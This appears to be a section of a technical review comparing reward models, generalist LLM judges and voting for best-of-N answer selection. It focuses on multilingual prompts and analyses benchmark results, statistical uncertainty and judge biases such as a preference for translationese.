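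*ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) groups similar answers before choosing one. For every two answers, it adds up the overlap in single words, word pairs and word triples, and uses the total as the strength of the link between them in a network. It splits the network in two where the links are weakest, keeps the larger part, and repeats this until no clear split remains. It then picks the answer with the strongest links to the rest of its group. If three birthday speeches tell one family story and two tell another, this method picks the most typical of the three, whereas simple averaging might pick a speech that mixes both stories.

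ModeX raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 71.0% for a single answer to 78.0% with 16 candidates from a Qwen model. An LLM judge that picked from the same number of candidates reached 74.7%, and a reward model reached 82.0%. ModeX beat both on news summaries, but these were scored with ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary and so favours methods like ModeX that select by shared words. Picking the answer with the lowest perplexity matched ModeX exactly on the Qwen model's mathematics problems and almost exactly on its summaries.

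Choi and Li acknowledge that word overlap can miss a good paraphrase, and that ModeX will select a mistake if the model repeats it in most of its samples. In a birthday speech, an original idea counts against a candidate just as an error does. Comparing candidates by similarity could still filter out some failures, such as a speech that switches to English halfway through. That speech shares few words with four that stay in Spanish, so it would rarely be selected.

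Wu, Fernandes and colleagues compared similarity measures with an LLM judge on open-ended English prompts. With the same 30 candidates, MBR gained 1.3 points on AlpacaEval when it measured similarity by shared words, and 1.5 when it used BERTScore, a neural measure. Comparing embeddings of the answers' overall meaning lost 1.4 points, while using the Prometheus judge gained 3.6.

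## Does a generalist judge match reward models on multilingual prompts?

Khairi and colleagues ran the main head-to-head comparison, in English and six other languages. Every selector chose from the same hedged pools of five answers, generated by Aya Expanse 8B or Qwen3 8B. The reward model was INF-ORM (70 billion parameters). The generalist judge, Command A (111 billion parameters), used either CHOPS, which compares all five answers in one call, or X-MBR, which adds references in another language. GPT-4o decided which answers won.

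For the final tests they also used min-p sampling, which excludes any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's. They set the fraction at 0.2, so if the most probable token has a probability of 60%, the model can't draw any token below 12%. This makes very bad samples less common.

### Gains over the greedy answer

The table shows win rate gains over greedy decoding, in points:

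| Prompts | Generating model | Reward model | CHOPS | X-MBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six other languages | Aya | +16.3 | +17.3 | +15.7 |
| Six other languages | Qwen | +5.9 | +8.3 | +9.4 |
| English | Aya | +19.6 | +14.4 | +16.8 |
| English | Qwen | +2.0 | +7.6 | +8.8 |

All three selectors improved on greedy decoding for both models. Outside English, the judge's two methods, CHOPS and X-MBR, both beat the reward model with Qwen, but with Aya the reward model ranked between them. Averaged over the two models, the gains outside English were 11.1 points for the reward model, 12.8 for CHOPS and 12.5 for X-MBR. In English, the reward model had the largest gain with Aya and the smallest with Qwen.

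Qwen may have gained less because its greedy answers were already better, which probably left less for any selector to improve. In languages other than English, they won 42.1% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Aya's won 25.8%.

### How much of the difference is chance?

Khairi and colleagues also published results for each language from a run without min-p. Each open-ended gain has a ± figure of between 5.4 and 6.1 points, which they don't define, but it is almost certainly one standard error. If a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, the standard error of the average over n prompts is at most

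1 / √n

That is 6.3 points for 250 prompts and 4.5 points for 498. The published figures therefore fit 250 prompts per language, about half the 498 in the full test set. The single-language gains also fit, because they are all multiples of 0.4 points, or one prompt in 250.

Each gain is the win rate minus the loss rate, so a gain of 17.3 points with no ties is a win rate of 58.7%.

The 95% confidence interval for one model in one language is about ±11–12 points. Averaging over two models and six languages reduces the standard error to about 1.7 points for each selector and about 2.4 for the difference between two selectors. The true error of the difference could be smaller, because the selectors sometimes choose the same answer, or larger, because the prompts are translations of the same questions and so the six languages aren't independent tests. Either way, leads of 1.7 points for CHOPS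 and 1.5 for X-MBR could easily be due to chance.

The English results are even less reliable. When min-p was added, the reward model's gain rose from 5.2 to 19.6 points with Aya but fell from 12.8 to 2.0 with Qwen. There is no obvious reason why min-p should help so much with one generating model and hurt with the other, and the difference between two such gains has a standard error of about 8 points. The 19.6-point gain is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is the better selector in English.

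The reward model's gain with Aya outside English is also in doubt. The main results table gives 16.3 points, but a chart in the same paper gives 12.4 for what seems to be the same test. Both give CHOPS 17.3. If the chart is right, CHOPS's average lead over the reward model is 3.7 points instead of 1.7.

### Does the judge's lead hold up elsewhere?

A small lead would be more convincing if it appeared in every test. The next table gives average gains outside English for the two 8-billion-parameter models. In the last row, the opponent is Gemini 2.0 Flash and the gain is the increase in win rate over greedy decoding, so the sizes of those gains can't be compared with the others.

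| Test | Reward model | Ordinary judge MBR | CHOPS | X-MBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development prompts | +7.0 | +8.1 | +7.1 | +12.9 |
| Test prompts, without min-p | +6.3 | +4.1 | +10.1 | +10.5 |
| Test prompts, with min-p | +11.1 | – | +12.8 | +12.5 |
| Against Gemini | +6.4 | – | +5.0 | +6.8 |

On the development prompts, ordinary MBR with Command A was 1.1 points ahead of the reward model. Khairi and colleagues concluded from this that a general-purpose judge can outperform a specialised reward model. On the test prompts, however, the same method was 2.2 points behind. Neither difference is large enough to show which is better.

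X-MBR beat the reward model in all four rows, but its lead ranged from 5.9 points on the development prompts to 0.4 against Gemini. The 5.9-point lead is probably inflated, because Khairi and colleagues used the development prompts to choose the language of the references. CHOPS was level with the reward model on the development prompts, ahead on the test prompts and slightly behind against Gemini.

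The average gain of 6.8 points against Gemini reported in the paper's summary is for X-MBR. The reward model gained almost as much from choosing among five answers. In English, the reward model gained 7.6 points against Gemini with Aya, compared with 2.8 for CHOPS and 3.6 for X-MBR. With Qwen, all three gained less than 3 points.

There is therefore good evidence that Command A can match INF-ORM on open-ended prompts in these six languages, provided it compares the answers instead of rating them separately. The evidence that it outperforms INF-ORM is suggestive with X-MBR and weaker with CHOPS.

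Because performance is so close, the choice could depend on compute. CHOPS needs less compute than the judge's other method, but it still uses a larger model than INF-ORM and has to generate a checklist and an explanation. A developer who already has a good reward model for these languages would gain little by replacing it. One who already runs a large multilingual model could use it as a selector without training or hosting another model.

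### Command A choosing among its own answers

In the tests above, the judge was about 14 times the size of the models whose answers it assessed. Its success might depend on that gap, since a much stronger model can spot mistakes that it wouldn't make itself. Khairi and colleagues therefore had Command A generate the five answers as well as choose among them. The gains over its own greedy answers were:

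| Prompts | Reward model | CHOPS | X-MBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +1.6 | +6.0 | +7.6 |
| Six other languages | +7.5 | +10.7 | +10.4 |

The judge still improved on greedy decoding, so it doesn't need to be stronger than the generating model. Outside English, it led the reward model by about 3 points. With only one generating model, each average has a standard error of at least 2.4 points, so this lead could also be luck, although most earlier results point the same way. A general bias towards Command A's style can't easily explain the lead, because Command A wrote all five candidates.

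The headline figures make the difference look larger. The paper's summary gives Command A a gain of 9.0 points, and in the introduction to their preprint Khairi and colleagues contrast this with 4.5 for the reward model, so the judge appears to be twice as good. Both figures are simple averages of the two rows in the table:

X-MBR: (7.6 + 10.4) / 2 = 9.0

Reward model: (1.6 + 7.5) / 2 ≈ 4.5

English therefore counts as much as the six other languages together. If all seven languages count equally, X-MBR gains 10.0 points and the reward model 6.6. Its lead shrinks from 4.5 points to 3.4, and the judge's gain is about one and a half times the reward model's instead of double. Half the weight in each headline figure comes from a single set of English comparisons with a standard error of around 6 points.

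### Were the two selectors evenly matched?

Khairi and colleagues chose their judge, Command A, for its multilingual performance and their reward model for its English performance. Command A averaged 84.5% on M-RewardBench, the translated version of RewardBench. It was the best open judge they considered and scored between two versions of GPT-4o, which averaged 81.1% and 85.8%.

A reward model trained for many languages might have been a stronger baseline. The researchers had such a model in-house and used it to calculate hope and risk. In *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, Khairi and colleagues report that it averages 87.6% on M-RewardBench, 3.1 points more than Command A. They used it as the selector in that later study but did not compare it with CHOPS or X-MBR.

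The reward model also had an advantage, because it was trained partly on GPT-4o's ratings and GPT-4o was used to decide the wins. It's hard to tell which advantage was larger. Command A also has over 50% more parameters than INF-ORM, so the comparison can't separate the effect of selector type from that of size. The results cover only one strong multilingual judge and one strong reward model trained mostly on English preferences. A newer reward model with multilingual training could change the result.

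### Mathematics and translation

The reward model has a clearer advantage on tasks with a more definite standard of quality. Khairi and colleagues used the same selectors on MGSM, where the gain is in percentage points of accuracy, and on translation from English, where it is in points on XComet-XL. This is an automatic measure that compares a translation with a human one. The results outside English, with min-p, were:

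| Task | Generating model | Reward model | CHOPS | X-MBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Aya | +9.6 | +6.2 | +7.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen | +3.7 | +2.2 | +3.9 |
| Translation | Aya | +1.04 | +0.72 | +0.20 |
| Translation | Qwen | +1.43 | +1.12 | +0.93 |

The reward model came first in every row except mathematics with Qwen, where X-MBR was 0.2 points ahead. The breakdown without min-p is more convincing because the pattern is so consistent. In mathematics, the reward model beat CHOPS in all 14 combinations of language and generating model, and X-MBR in 13. In translation, it beat both methods in all 12 combinations. On open-ended prompts, however, CHOPS beat the reward model in 8 of 14 combinations, lost in 5 and tied in 1.

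Reward models probably have the advantage on mathematics because they are trained heavily on it. Developers can produce any number of pairs of right and wrong solutions, but they have no comparable supply for tasks like writing a birthday speech. In *Making, not Taking*, Khairi and colleagues found that their in-house reward model came within 0.8 to 2.8 points of a perfect selector on MGSM in all seven languages they tested, which left a judge little room to improve on it.

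X-MBR did particularly badly at translation. Without min-p, the Aya translations it chose scored lower than those from greedy decoding in all six languages. The method probably doesn't suit the task, because an English reference can hardly help the judge decide which Japanese translation of an English text is best.

### When voting beats judging

If answers can be counted, a judge may be worse than no judge at all. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, tested this on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Three models with 70 or 72 billion parameters each produced four answers per question. The same model then compared every pair in both orders, and the answer with the most wins was selected. The alternative was a majority vote. The table gives accuracy when all four answers came from the same English question:

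| Model | Majority vote | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 53.4% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.6% | 47.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 57.2% | 57.1% |

Gao and colleagues also tried paraphrased questions and questions translated into several languages. The judge did worse than voting in all 12 comparisons, although the gap was always small for R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

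The gap between voting and judging was largest when Llama chose from pools that mixed languages. With human-translated questions, voting reached 50.2% and judging 39.3%. In these pools, an answer's language often mattered more than its correctness. Qwen2.5-72B chose the English answer 42.3% of the time when that answer was right and 39.3% when it was wrong. It chose the Thai answer 7.4% of the time when that answer was right and 6.2% when it was wrong.

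Ordinary best-of-N pools are mostly in one language, so this bias would rarely matter there. Voting doesn't work for open-ended prompts, but a developer whose users also ask questions with definite answers would do better to use voting for those and the judge for the rest.

### What training adds to a judge

Command A had no special training for judging. In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested how much such training helps. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on evaluations and compared them with the original versions. The training evaluations were in English, French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, and most were generated by other language models.

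For the selection test, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct generated 30 answers to each m-ArenaHard prompt in French, Chinese and Hindi, at a temperature of 0.3. The judge rated each answer separately from 1 to 5, and the program picked at random among those tied for the highest rating. Llama 3.3 70B was the grader. The table shows the expected win rate against the greedy answer, averaged over the three languages, so 50% means no improvement:

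| Judge size | Original Qwen2.5 | M-Prometheus |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 54.3% | 63.0% |
| 7 billion | 55.9% | 66.4% |
| 14 billion | 54.6% | 64.4% |

Training added about 9 or 10 points at every size. Increasing the untrained judge from 3 to 14 billion parameters added almost nothing, and the smallest trained judge easily beat the largest untrained one. In Chinese, all three untrained judges chose answers slightly worse than those from greedy decoding.

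By the usual measure, the original models were decent evaluators. The 14-billion version was correct on 80.8% of pairs in M-RewardBench, compared with 79.5% for the trained judge of the same size. But in M-RewardBench a judge picks the better of two answers, while in the selection test it had to rate each answer separately. A general-purpose model may therefore compare answers well but rate them badly, and a benchmark of comparisons won't show this. This result fits the preliminary trial, in which Command A's separate ratings couldn't compete with a reward model, and is better evidence because it includes figures for several languages.

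It is less clear whether the training has to be multilingual. Prometheus 2 7B, trained only on English evaluations, reached 62.6%, so much of the skill carries over between languages, as it does in reward models. Pombal and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B only on English evaluations. They report an average of 61.4%, but their results for the three languages (64.1%, 57.2% and 80.2%) average 67.2%. Their best version of the judge, which added evaluations written directly in three other languages, reached 68.7%. Multilingual data therefore added either 7.3 or 1.5 points, depending on which average is right.

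These results provide little evidence of how M-Prometheus would compare with a reward model, because the study didn't include one. M-Prometheus was also trained on all three test languages. The generating model was small, and the gains were particularly large in Hindi, where the 14-billion-parameter judge reached 81.8%. The 8-billion-parameter models in the main comparison probably made fewer obvious mistakes, which may be why Khairi and colleagues needed a larger judge than M-Prometheus.

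### Larger judges as raters

In *Making, not Taking*, Khairi and colleagues tested a wider range of model sizes, using Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and then Command A. Each model rated the candidates from 1 to 5 and selected the highest-rated one. Each also wrote a new answer that combined the candidates. The smaller models were more useful as raters than as writers, but this advantage disappeared as size increased. Khairi and colleagues relate this to scoring benchmarks, where trained classifiers outperform even Gemini 2.5 Pro.

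The rating prompt may have contributed. It describes each level in some detail, but a 4 is an error-free, expert-level answer that might need a quick change of tone or length, and a 5 needs no change. If a capable model writes five good speeches, most will probably get a 4 or a 5, and a larger judge cannot express any finer distinction it can make.

### The comparison in English

More evidence on the choice between judges and reward models comes from JETTS, an English benchmark that Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, built to test judges as selectors. Each pool contains one greedy answer and nine sampled ones, from generating models with 6.7 to 72 billion parameters. The prompts cover mathematics, code and instruction following. The measure is

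helpfulness = (selected − greedy) / (perfect − greedy)

where each term is the average performance of the answers chosen that way. Zero means no better than greedy decoding, and 1 means that the selector always found the best answer in the pool. Some of the results were:

| Selector | Helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 |
| Best reward model | 0.113 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 |
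| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 |
| Random choice | −0.193 |

Two of the 70-billion-parameter judges beat the best reward model, but the three reward models had only 8 or 27 billion parameters. No judge with 12 billion parameters or fewer came close to the best reward model. The judges also needed more calls, because Zhou and colleagues had them compare every pair of candidates in both orders. For ten candidates, that takes 90 calls, compared with ten for a reward model.

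Nearly all of these are specialised judges. The one generalist, Llama 3.1 8B prompted as a judge, did about as well as greedy decoding. Specialised judges of similar size did significantly better on instruction following and somewhat better on mathematics, but worse on code. So training a judge can reduce its ability outside conversation, which may be one reason to prefer a generalist when prompts vary widely.

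The differences between tasks resemble those in the multilingual study. Judges helped most with instruction following, helped less with mathematics, and mostly made code worse. On mathematics problems with an extractable answer, no judge reliably beat a majority vote. Within instruction following, judges improved the win rate on AlpacaEval, the set closest to ordinary open-ended requests, but did worse than greedy decoding on IFEval, where a program checks whether the answer followed exact instructions such as a word limit.

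JETTS also suggests that leaderboards understate the value of a large judge. On RewardBench, Skywork-Critic 8B scored only 4 points below the 70B version, yet as a selector it achieved less than a quarter of the larger model's helpfulness. Zhou and colleagues note that RewardBench pairs answers from different models, so a judge can often identify the better one by its style. Answers sampled from one model have much the same style, so the judge must compare their content, which is harder.

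Larger judges did better mainly when they compared answers. When judges rated answers separately from 1 to 5, many gave most of the pool a 4 or a 5, and the most lenient gave all ten candidates the same high rating. Making the judge larger relative to the generating model improved separate ratings slightly in mathematics and, if anything, made them worse in instruction following. This and the flat results for Qwen2.5 suggest that a larger model of that generation would not have fixed separate ratings by itself. Newer models may be different, since GPT-5.2's separate ratings were much better in Landesberg's English tests.

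## How does the quality of selection vary by language?

The main selection results outside English are averages over six languages, and the figures for each language are too imprecise to show where selection works best. Most of the evidence on individual languages comes from an easier task, in which a judge or reward model picks the better of two answers when researchers already know which is better. These tests cover many more languages, but a selector that does well on them may still choose badly from a pool of samples.

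### Two tests of multilingual judging

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built *M-REWARDBENCH* by translating the English pairs of RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate, then removing prompts that had several translation errors or depended on English-specific concepts. This left 2,869 pairs per language, of which 1,430 test reasoning, 736 safety, 407 harder chat and 296 ordinary chat. They also added 800 pairs of translations between English and German or Chinese, using scores from human translators. About half of the main test is therefore reasoning, and only a tenth is ordinary chat, which resembles open-ended requests such as writing a birthday speech.

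The pairs are the same in every language, so a lower score in Hebrew could be due to the translation but can't be due to harder questions. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with a weaker system, accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. They also asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to pick the better answer in a sample of pairs. The speakers agreed with the original English labels 80–87% of the time at first, and 94–98% after the researchers had cleaned the data and discussed disagreements with them.

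Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *MM-EVAL*, used less translation and added problems that don't arise in English. The chat pairs come from conversations that people wrote and ranked. For the language-mixing pairs, GPT-4o inserted foreign words into a good answer to make the worse one, and the researchers checked the result. The linguistics pairs ask about rhymes, alphabetical order and words that sound alike. The table compares GPT-4o with Skywork-Reward 8B, a reward model from the developers of the preference data used to train INF-ORM:

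| Part of MM-Eval | Pairs | Languages | GPT-4o | Skywork-Reward 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,970 | 11 | 82.9% | 74.6% |
| Chat | 444 | 7 | 73.0% | 63.5% |
| Linguistics | 450 | 6 | 87.1% | 77.5% |
| Language mixing | 1,203 | 7 | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Safety | 914 | 10 | 37.6% | 81.7% |
| All pairs | 4,981 | 18 | 69.9% | 76.2% |

The reward model scores higher overall only because of its results on safety and language mixing. On chat, the part closest to everyday open-ended prompts, the generalist judge leads by 9.5 points. But none of the 12 models that Son and colleagues tested reached 75% on chat, where random guessing would score 50%.

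The language-mixing result matters for selection because mixed-language answers turn up among samples. In almost a third of pairs, GPT-4o failed to prefer the clean answer over the one with foreign words. A judge like that could easily choose the Spanish speech that switches to English halfway through, unless its instructions mention the problem.

### Accuracy by model

Scores on both tests have risen since 2024. The years below are those in which researchers published the results:

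| Model | Type | Year | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus 14B | Specialised judge | 2025 | 79.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o, earlier version | Generalist judge | 2024 | 81.1% | 69.9% |
| Command A | Generalist judge | 2025 | 84.5% | – |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | Generalist judge | 2025 | 85.8% | – |
| Qwen3 8B | Generalist judge | 2025 | 86.5% | 81.8% |
| Cohere's in-house model | Reward model | 2025 | 87.6% | – |
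| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generalist judge | 2026 | 88.1% | 77.5% |
| mR3 14B | Specialised judge | 2025 | 89.1% | 85.9% |
| DIBJudge 8B | Specialised judge | 2026 | 91.4% | 87.5% |

The figures for Command A, the newer GPT-4o and Cohere's reward model come from Khairi and colleagues. *mR3* reports those for M-Prometheus, Qwen3 and mR3 itself, and *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* those for Gemini and DIBJudge. All the generalist models in the table date from 2024 or 2025, so the table probably understates what current generalists can do.

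Qwen3 8B, which has no special training as a judge, scores 2 points higher than Command A, a model about 14 times its size. Qwen3 8B was one of the two models whose answers Command A assessed in the main selection experiments. If only accuracy on pairs mattered, Khairi and colleagues could have had Qwen3 8B choose among its own answers.

### Accuracy by language

A common scale ranks languages by how much data exists for training and testing models, from class 0 (almost none) to class 5 (the most). All the languages in M-RewardBench are in class 3 or above, and class 3 includes Greek, Hebrew, Indonesian, Romanian and Ukrainian. The strongest generalist judges vary little across these languages. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the original test, scored between 81.9% in Persian and 85.2% in French.

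Reward models varied more. Gureja and colleagues found that generalist judges lost about 3 points on average between English and the other languages, while classifier reward models lost more than 8. Many of the judges were much larger than the reward models, so a comparison at similar size is fairer. The table sets Gemma 2 9B, used as a judge, against URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, one of the two English-trained reward models that Gupta and Srikumar used for selection:

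| Language | Gemma 2 9B (judge) | URM 8B (reward model) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 77.6% | 79.8% |
| Chinese | 75.3% | 79.0% |
| Japanese | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| Hindi | 76.8% | 72.9% |
| Greek | 76.3% | 73.3% |
| Hebrew | 75.0% | 64.0% |
| Average of the six languages in the main selection experiments | 76.9% | 78.1% |
| Average of the 16 others | 76.5% | 75.5% |

The reward model is ahead of the judge in the languages that Khairi and colleagues tested and behind it in the rest. More than two thirds of the deficit comes from Hebrew, so the pattern is not a general rule, but it does suggest that a comparison limited to French, German, Japanese, Russian, Chinese and Spanish favours reward models. The contrast is much sharper on ordinary chat, where going from English to the other languages lowered the reward model's score by 20.8 points and the judge's by 0.6.

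The amount of training text doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy between languages. Averaged over all the models, accuracy was highest in Portuguese (68.7%) and lowest in Arabic (62.8%), although Arabic is in a higher resource class (5) than Portuguese (4).

MM-Eval is more informative for languages with less data. Accuracy in low-resource languages was 12.8 points lower than in English on linguistics and 18.4 points lower on safety, but higher on mathematics. The wrong mathematics solutions came from Qwen2.5-72B, which makes plausible mistakes in English but obvious ones in a language such as Swahili, where even a weak judge can spot them. Similarly, in Best-of-N selection, a judge could understand Swahili less well than German and still improve the Swahili answers more, because the Swahili candidates vary more in quality.

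### Why a good score on pairs may not carry over

Pairwise accuracy gives easy and close pairs equal weight, but best-of-N selection usually involves close pairs because samples from one model tend to be similar. Suppose three quarters of the pairs in a test are easy. One judge is right on 95% of the easy pairs and 55% of the close ones, and another is right on 87% and 79%. Both score 85% overall. In a pool of five similar speeches, nearly every comparison is close, so the first judge does little better than guessing, while the second is right about four times in five.

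M-Prometheus 14B is a real example: its untrained counterpart scored slightly higher on M-RewardBench but was a much worse selector.

Son and colleagues tested whether reward models' benchmark scores predict how well they select responses. They sampled 32 solutions to each problem in a multilingual set of competition mathematics and had five reward models with 7 to 13 billion parameters choose the best. MM-Eval scores explained 85% of the variation in how well the models selected, while RewardBench and M-RewardBench scores explained almost none.

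The test covered only mathematics, and with only five reward models, one unusual result could change this finding. The finding is still a reason not to choose a selector by its M-RewardBench score. A developer could learn more by collecting a few hundred pools of the product's own answers and having native speakers mark the best in each.

### Different verdicts on the same content

A judge that understands two languages equally well should give the same verdict on the same answer in both. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this with five models and 25 languages. They took question answering, mathematics, translation, summarisation and dialogue datasets that exist in parallel versions, and had each model judge the reference answer in every language, first as correct or incorrect and then from 1 to 5. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

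κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa measures how often verdicts on the same item in two languages agree, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Fu and Liu put the average at about 0.3, but their published figures average 0.24 for the correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for the ratings. GPT-4o was generally the most consistent. Agreement with the English verdicts was highest in European languages such as Spanish and German. In one case, the kappa between verdicts on Telugu and English mathematics answers was 0.002.

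These kappa values understate how consistent some judges are. Every answer in the study was a reference answer, so a good judge should accept nearly all of them, which makes chance agreement very high. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the question-answering items, so chance agreement was 95.4%, and its kappa of 0.14 corresponds to agreement of about 96%. Llama 3.3 70B had almost the same kappa on translations, 0.15, but it accepted only 53.6% of them, and its verdicts in two languages agreed just 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

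Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya Expanse, which Cohere trained for multilingual use. Asking for an explanation along with the rating helped a little. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports kappas between 0.20 and 0.55 for an untrained judge on six other datasets. A majority vote across languages raised that judge's accuracy by about a point on four of them but lowered it by 10 and 17 points on the other two. The most consistent verdicts, with a kappa of 0.55, were right only 56% of the time.

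Consistency between languages matters less for selection than it seems to, because a judge that is equally harsh on every answer in a language still ranks the answers in a same-language pool in the same order. Fu and Liu gave their judges no wrong answers, so their study can't show how well the judges rank answers within one language.

MM-Eval has a separate test that does include bad answers. It uses reading-comprehension exercises in 122 languages, each with a passage, a question and several choices. The good answer is a real exercise, and the bad one combines a passage, question and choices from different exercises, so it makes no sense. For each language i, Son and colleagues took the difference ΔSᵢ between the average rating of the good exercises and that of the bad ones. Their consistency index compares this with the largest difference in any language:

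LCI = average of ΔSᵢ / max ΔS, over all languages

If the difference is 4 points in English, 3 in Thai and 1 in Amharic, the index for these three languages is (1 + 0.75 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.67. The proprietary judges scored around 0.8 or more, while open judges and reward models generally scored no higher than 0.6.

In languages with less data, good exercises got lower ratings and bad ones got higher ratings. This is a particular problem for selection because the smaller gap makes ties more common and lets random errors reverse the order more easily.

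Son and colleagues also read the explanations that one judge, Prometheus 2 8x7B, gave for its ratings. It rated a good exercise 5 out of 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, where its explanation was that the question was unrelated to the passage. It rated a nonsensical exercise 1 in English but 5 in Amharic, where its explanation cited how well the passage supported the question. An explanation therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge has interpreted the answer correctly, and a developer who can't read Amharic would have no way to notice the mistake.

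### Training a judge in 72 languages

The mR3 researchers tried to improve on this with broader training. They started from more than 3 million examples in 125 languages, covering human preferences, general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. A larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the reasoning and verdict for each one. They discarded examples that the smaller GPT-OSS-20B solved in all five attempts, and trained Qwen3 models on 100,000 of the rest, in 72 languages.

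The gains over the untrained models were modest:

| Model size | M-RewardBench, before and after | MM-Eval, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 84.6% → 87.3% | 80.5% → 83.0% |
| 8 billion | 86.5% → 88.6% | 81.8% → 84.9% |
| 14 billion | 88.4% → 89.1% | 84.5% → 85.9% |

Most of mR3's advantage over older judges such as M-Prometheus therefore comes from its newer base model. The largest model gained the least from the training, so a developer who already runs a strong general-purpose model might gain even less.

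The study also compared languages for the judge's instructions and reasoning. Using English for both worked best, even when the answers were in another language, and translated instructions with English reasoning worked nearly as well. Models that reasoned in the language of the answer did much worse before training, but they improved most with training and ended up better than the untrained models reasoning in English. The results for English instructions support Khairi and colleagues' decision to write their judge's instructions in English for every language.

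Data filtering may have limited what the models learned about the weakest languages. The researchers kept an example only if GPT-OSS-120B reached the right verdict in all three combinations of instruction and reasoning language. This excludes bad reasoning, but also cases that the larger model could judge in English and not in, for example, Yorùbá.

### A preference for text that reads like a translation

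Translationese is text with the marks of translation, such as word order or phrasing carried over from another language. The DIBJudge researchers tested whether judges favour it. They chose ten languages at each of three levels of training data, with 200 items per language. For each item they took a human-written text and made a second version by machine-translating it into another language and back. GPT-4o then chose the better version, twice, with the order reversed the second time. The measure of bias is

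bias = consistent choices of the machine version / all consistent choices

If GPT-4o chose the same version both times for 160 of the 200 items, and chose the machine version for 48 of those, the bias would be 48/160, or 0.30. The bias was small in languages with plenty of data and rose steadily as data became scarcer.

In the first test, GPT-4o chose between a human translation and a machine-processed version of it, so the test doesn't quite compare natural writing with translation. The texts come from Belebele, which is also the source of the 122-language part of MM-Eval. As Son and colleagues note, people translated Belebele into its languages. Later tests of other judges also used open-ended answers and news summaries, and the same kind of bias appeared there.

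To explain it, the researchers measured how closely the judge's internal states for each text resembled those for English, and how predictable the text was given an English translation of it. The machine versions that won tended to be closer to English and more predictable than the human versions they beat. This fits the idea that a judge trained mostly on English rates text higher when it resembles English, though the correlation could have other causes.

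DIBJudge tries to remove both properties from the information on which the judge bases its verdict. During training, one part of the model encodes what the verdict needs, and another collects the misleading features. The loss has four terms:

loss = verdict error + β · compression + γ · bias error + λ · overlap

The compression term limits how much information the first part can pass on. The bias error is low when the second part accurately captures how English-like and predictable the text is. The overlap term penalises correlation between the two parts, which pushes these features out of the first part. After training, only the first part contributes to the verdict.

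Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this training method cut the bias by 80% on reading comprehension, 56% on open-ended answers and 75% on summaries. Accuracy also improved. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 2.8 points higher on M-RewardBench and 2.2 points higher on MM-Eval than mR3 8B, which has the same base model and training data. The correlation between an answer's length and its rating fell from 0.55 to 0.31, although the training hadn't targeted length.

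The study didn't test Best-of-N selection, so we don't know how much this would help there. All the candidates in a pool are machine-written, so the bias can't favour a machine over a person, but it could still favour the Japanese cover letter that reads most like translated English over one that sounds natural to a Japanese employer. M-RewardBench would reveal little of this, since both answers in most of its pairs are translations. Using English references, as X-MBR does, might make the problem worse.

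### Which judges have people checked?

Agreement between a judge and native speakers is better evidence than either benchmark, but few studies measure it in weakly covered languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* reviewed 33 papers from a large archive of language-technology research. Of these, 23 compared their judge with human verdicts or other trusted labels in at least one language, two checked only whether the judge gave consistent verdicts, and eight made no check. Some checks covered only English, even though the judge had assessed answers in several languages.

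GPT models served as judges in 26 of the papers and were the only judges in ten. Nineteen papers included at least one low-resource language (classes 0 to 3), but only eight drew half or more of their languages from that group. Maasai, Swahili and Yorùbá were the only languages from sub-Saharan Africa. No paper covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language. Three of the eight papers without a check used judges on low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yorùbá.

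Existing checks against human judgments give mixed results. In ten Indian languages, GPT-4 agreed with people at a kappa of 0.49 when it chose between two answers and 0.31 when it rated one at a time. Agreement was particularly low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi for comparisons, and in Bengali and Odia for ratings. This is some of the best evidence that comparing answers works better than rating them separately outside the major languages, because it measures both methods against human judgments. Another study found a kappa of only 0.03 between GPT-4o and human raters on the overall quality of summaries.

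One of the reviewed studies compared 13 judges with human ratings of open-ended answers in 16 languages, drawn from a set that ranges from German and Japanese to Icelandic and Kannada. Command A, the judge in the main selection experiments, came third, behind Claude 4 and GPT-4.1. The best judges ranked whole systems almost as people did, but agreed with them only moderately on individual answers, which selection depends on.

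### Languages outside the selection experiments

Khairi and colleagues tested selection only in high-resource languages. Of the six languages they tested besides English, Russian is in class 4 and the others are in class 5. Pombal and colleagues' experiment with M-Prometheus added Hindi, also in class 4. Gupta and Srikumar's headline averages also include Punjabi, from class 2, and Telugu, from class 1.

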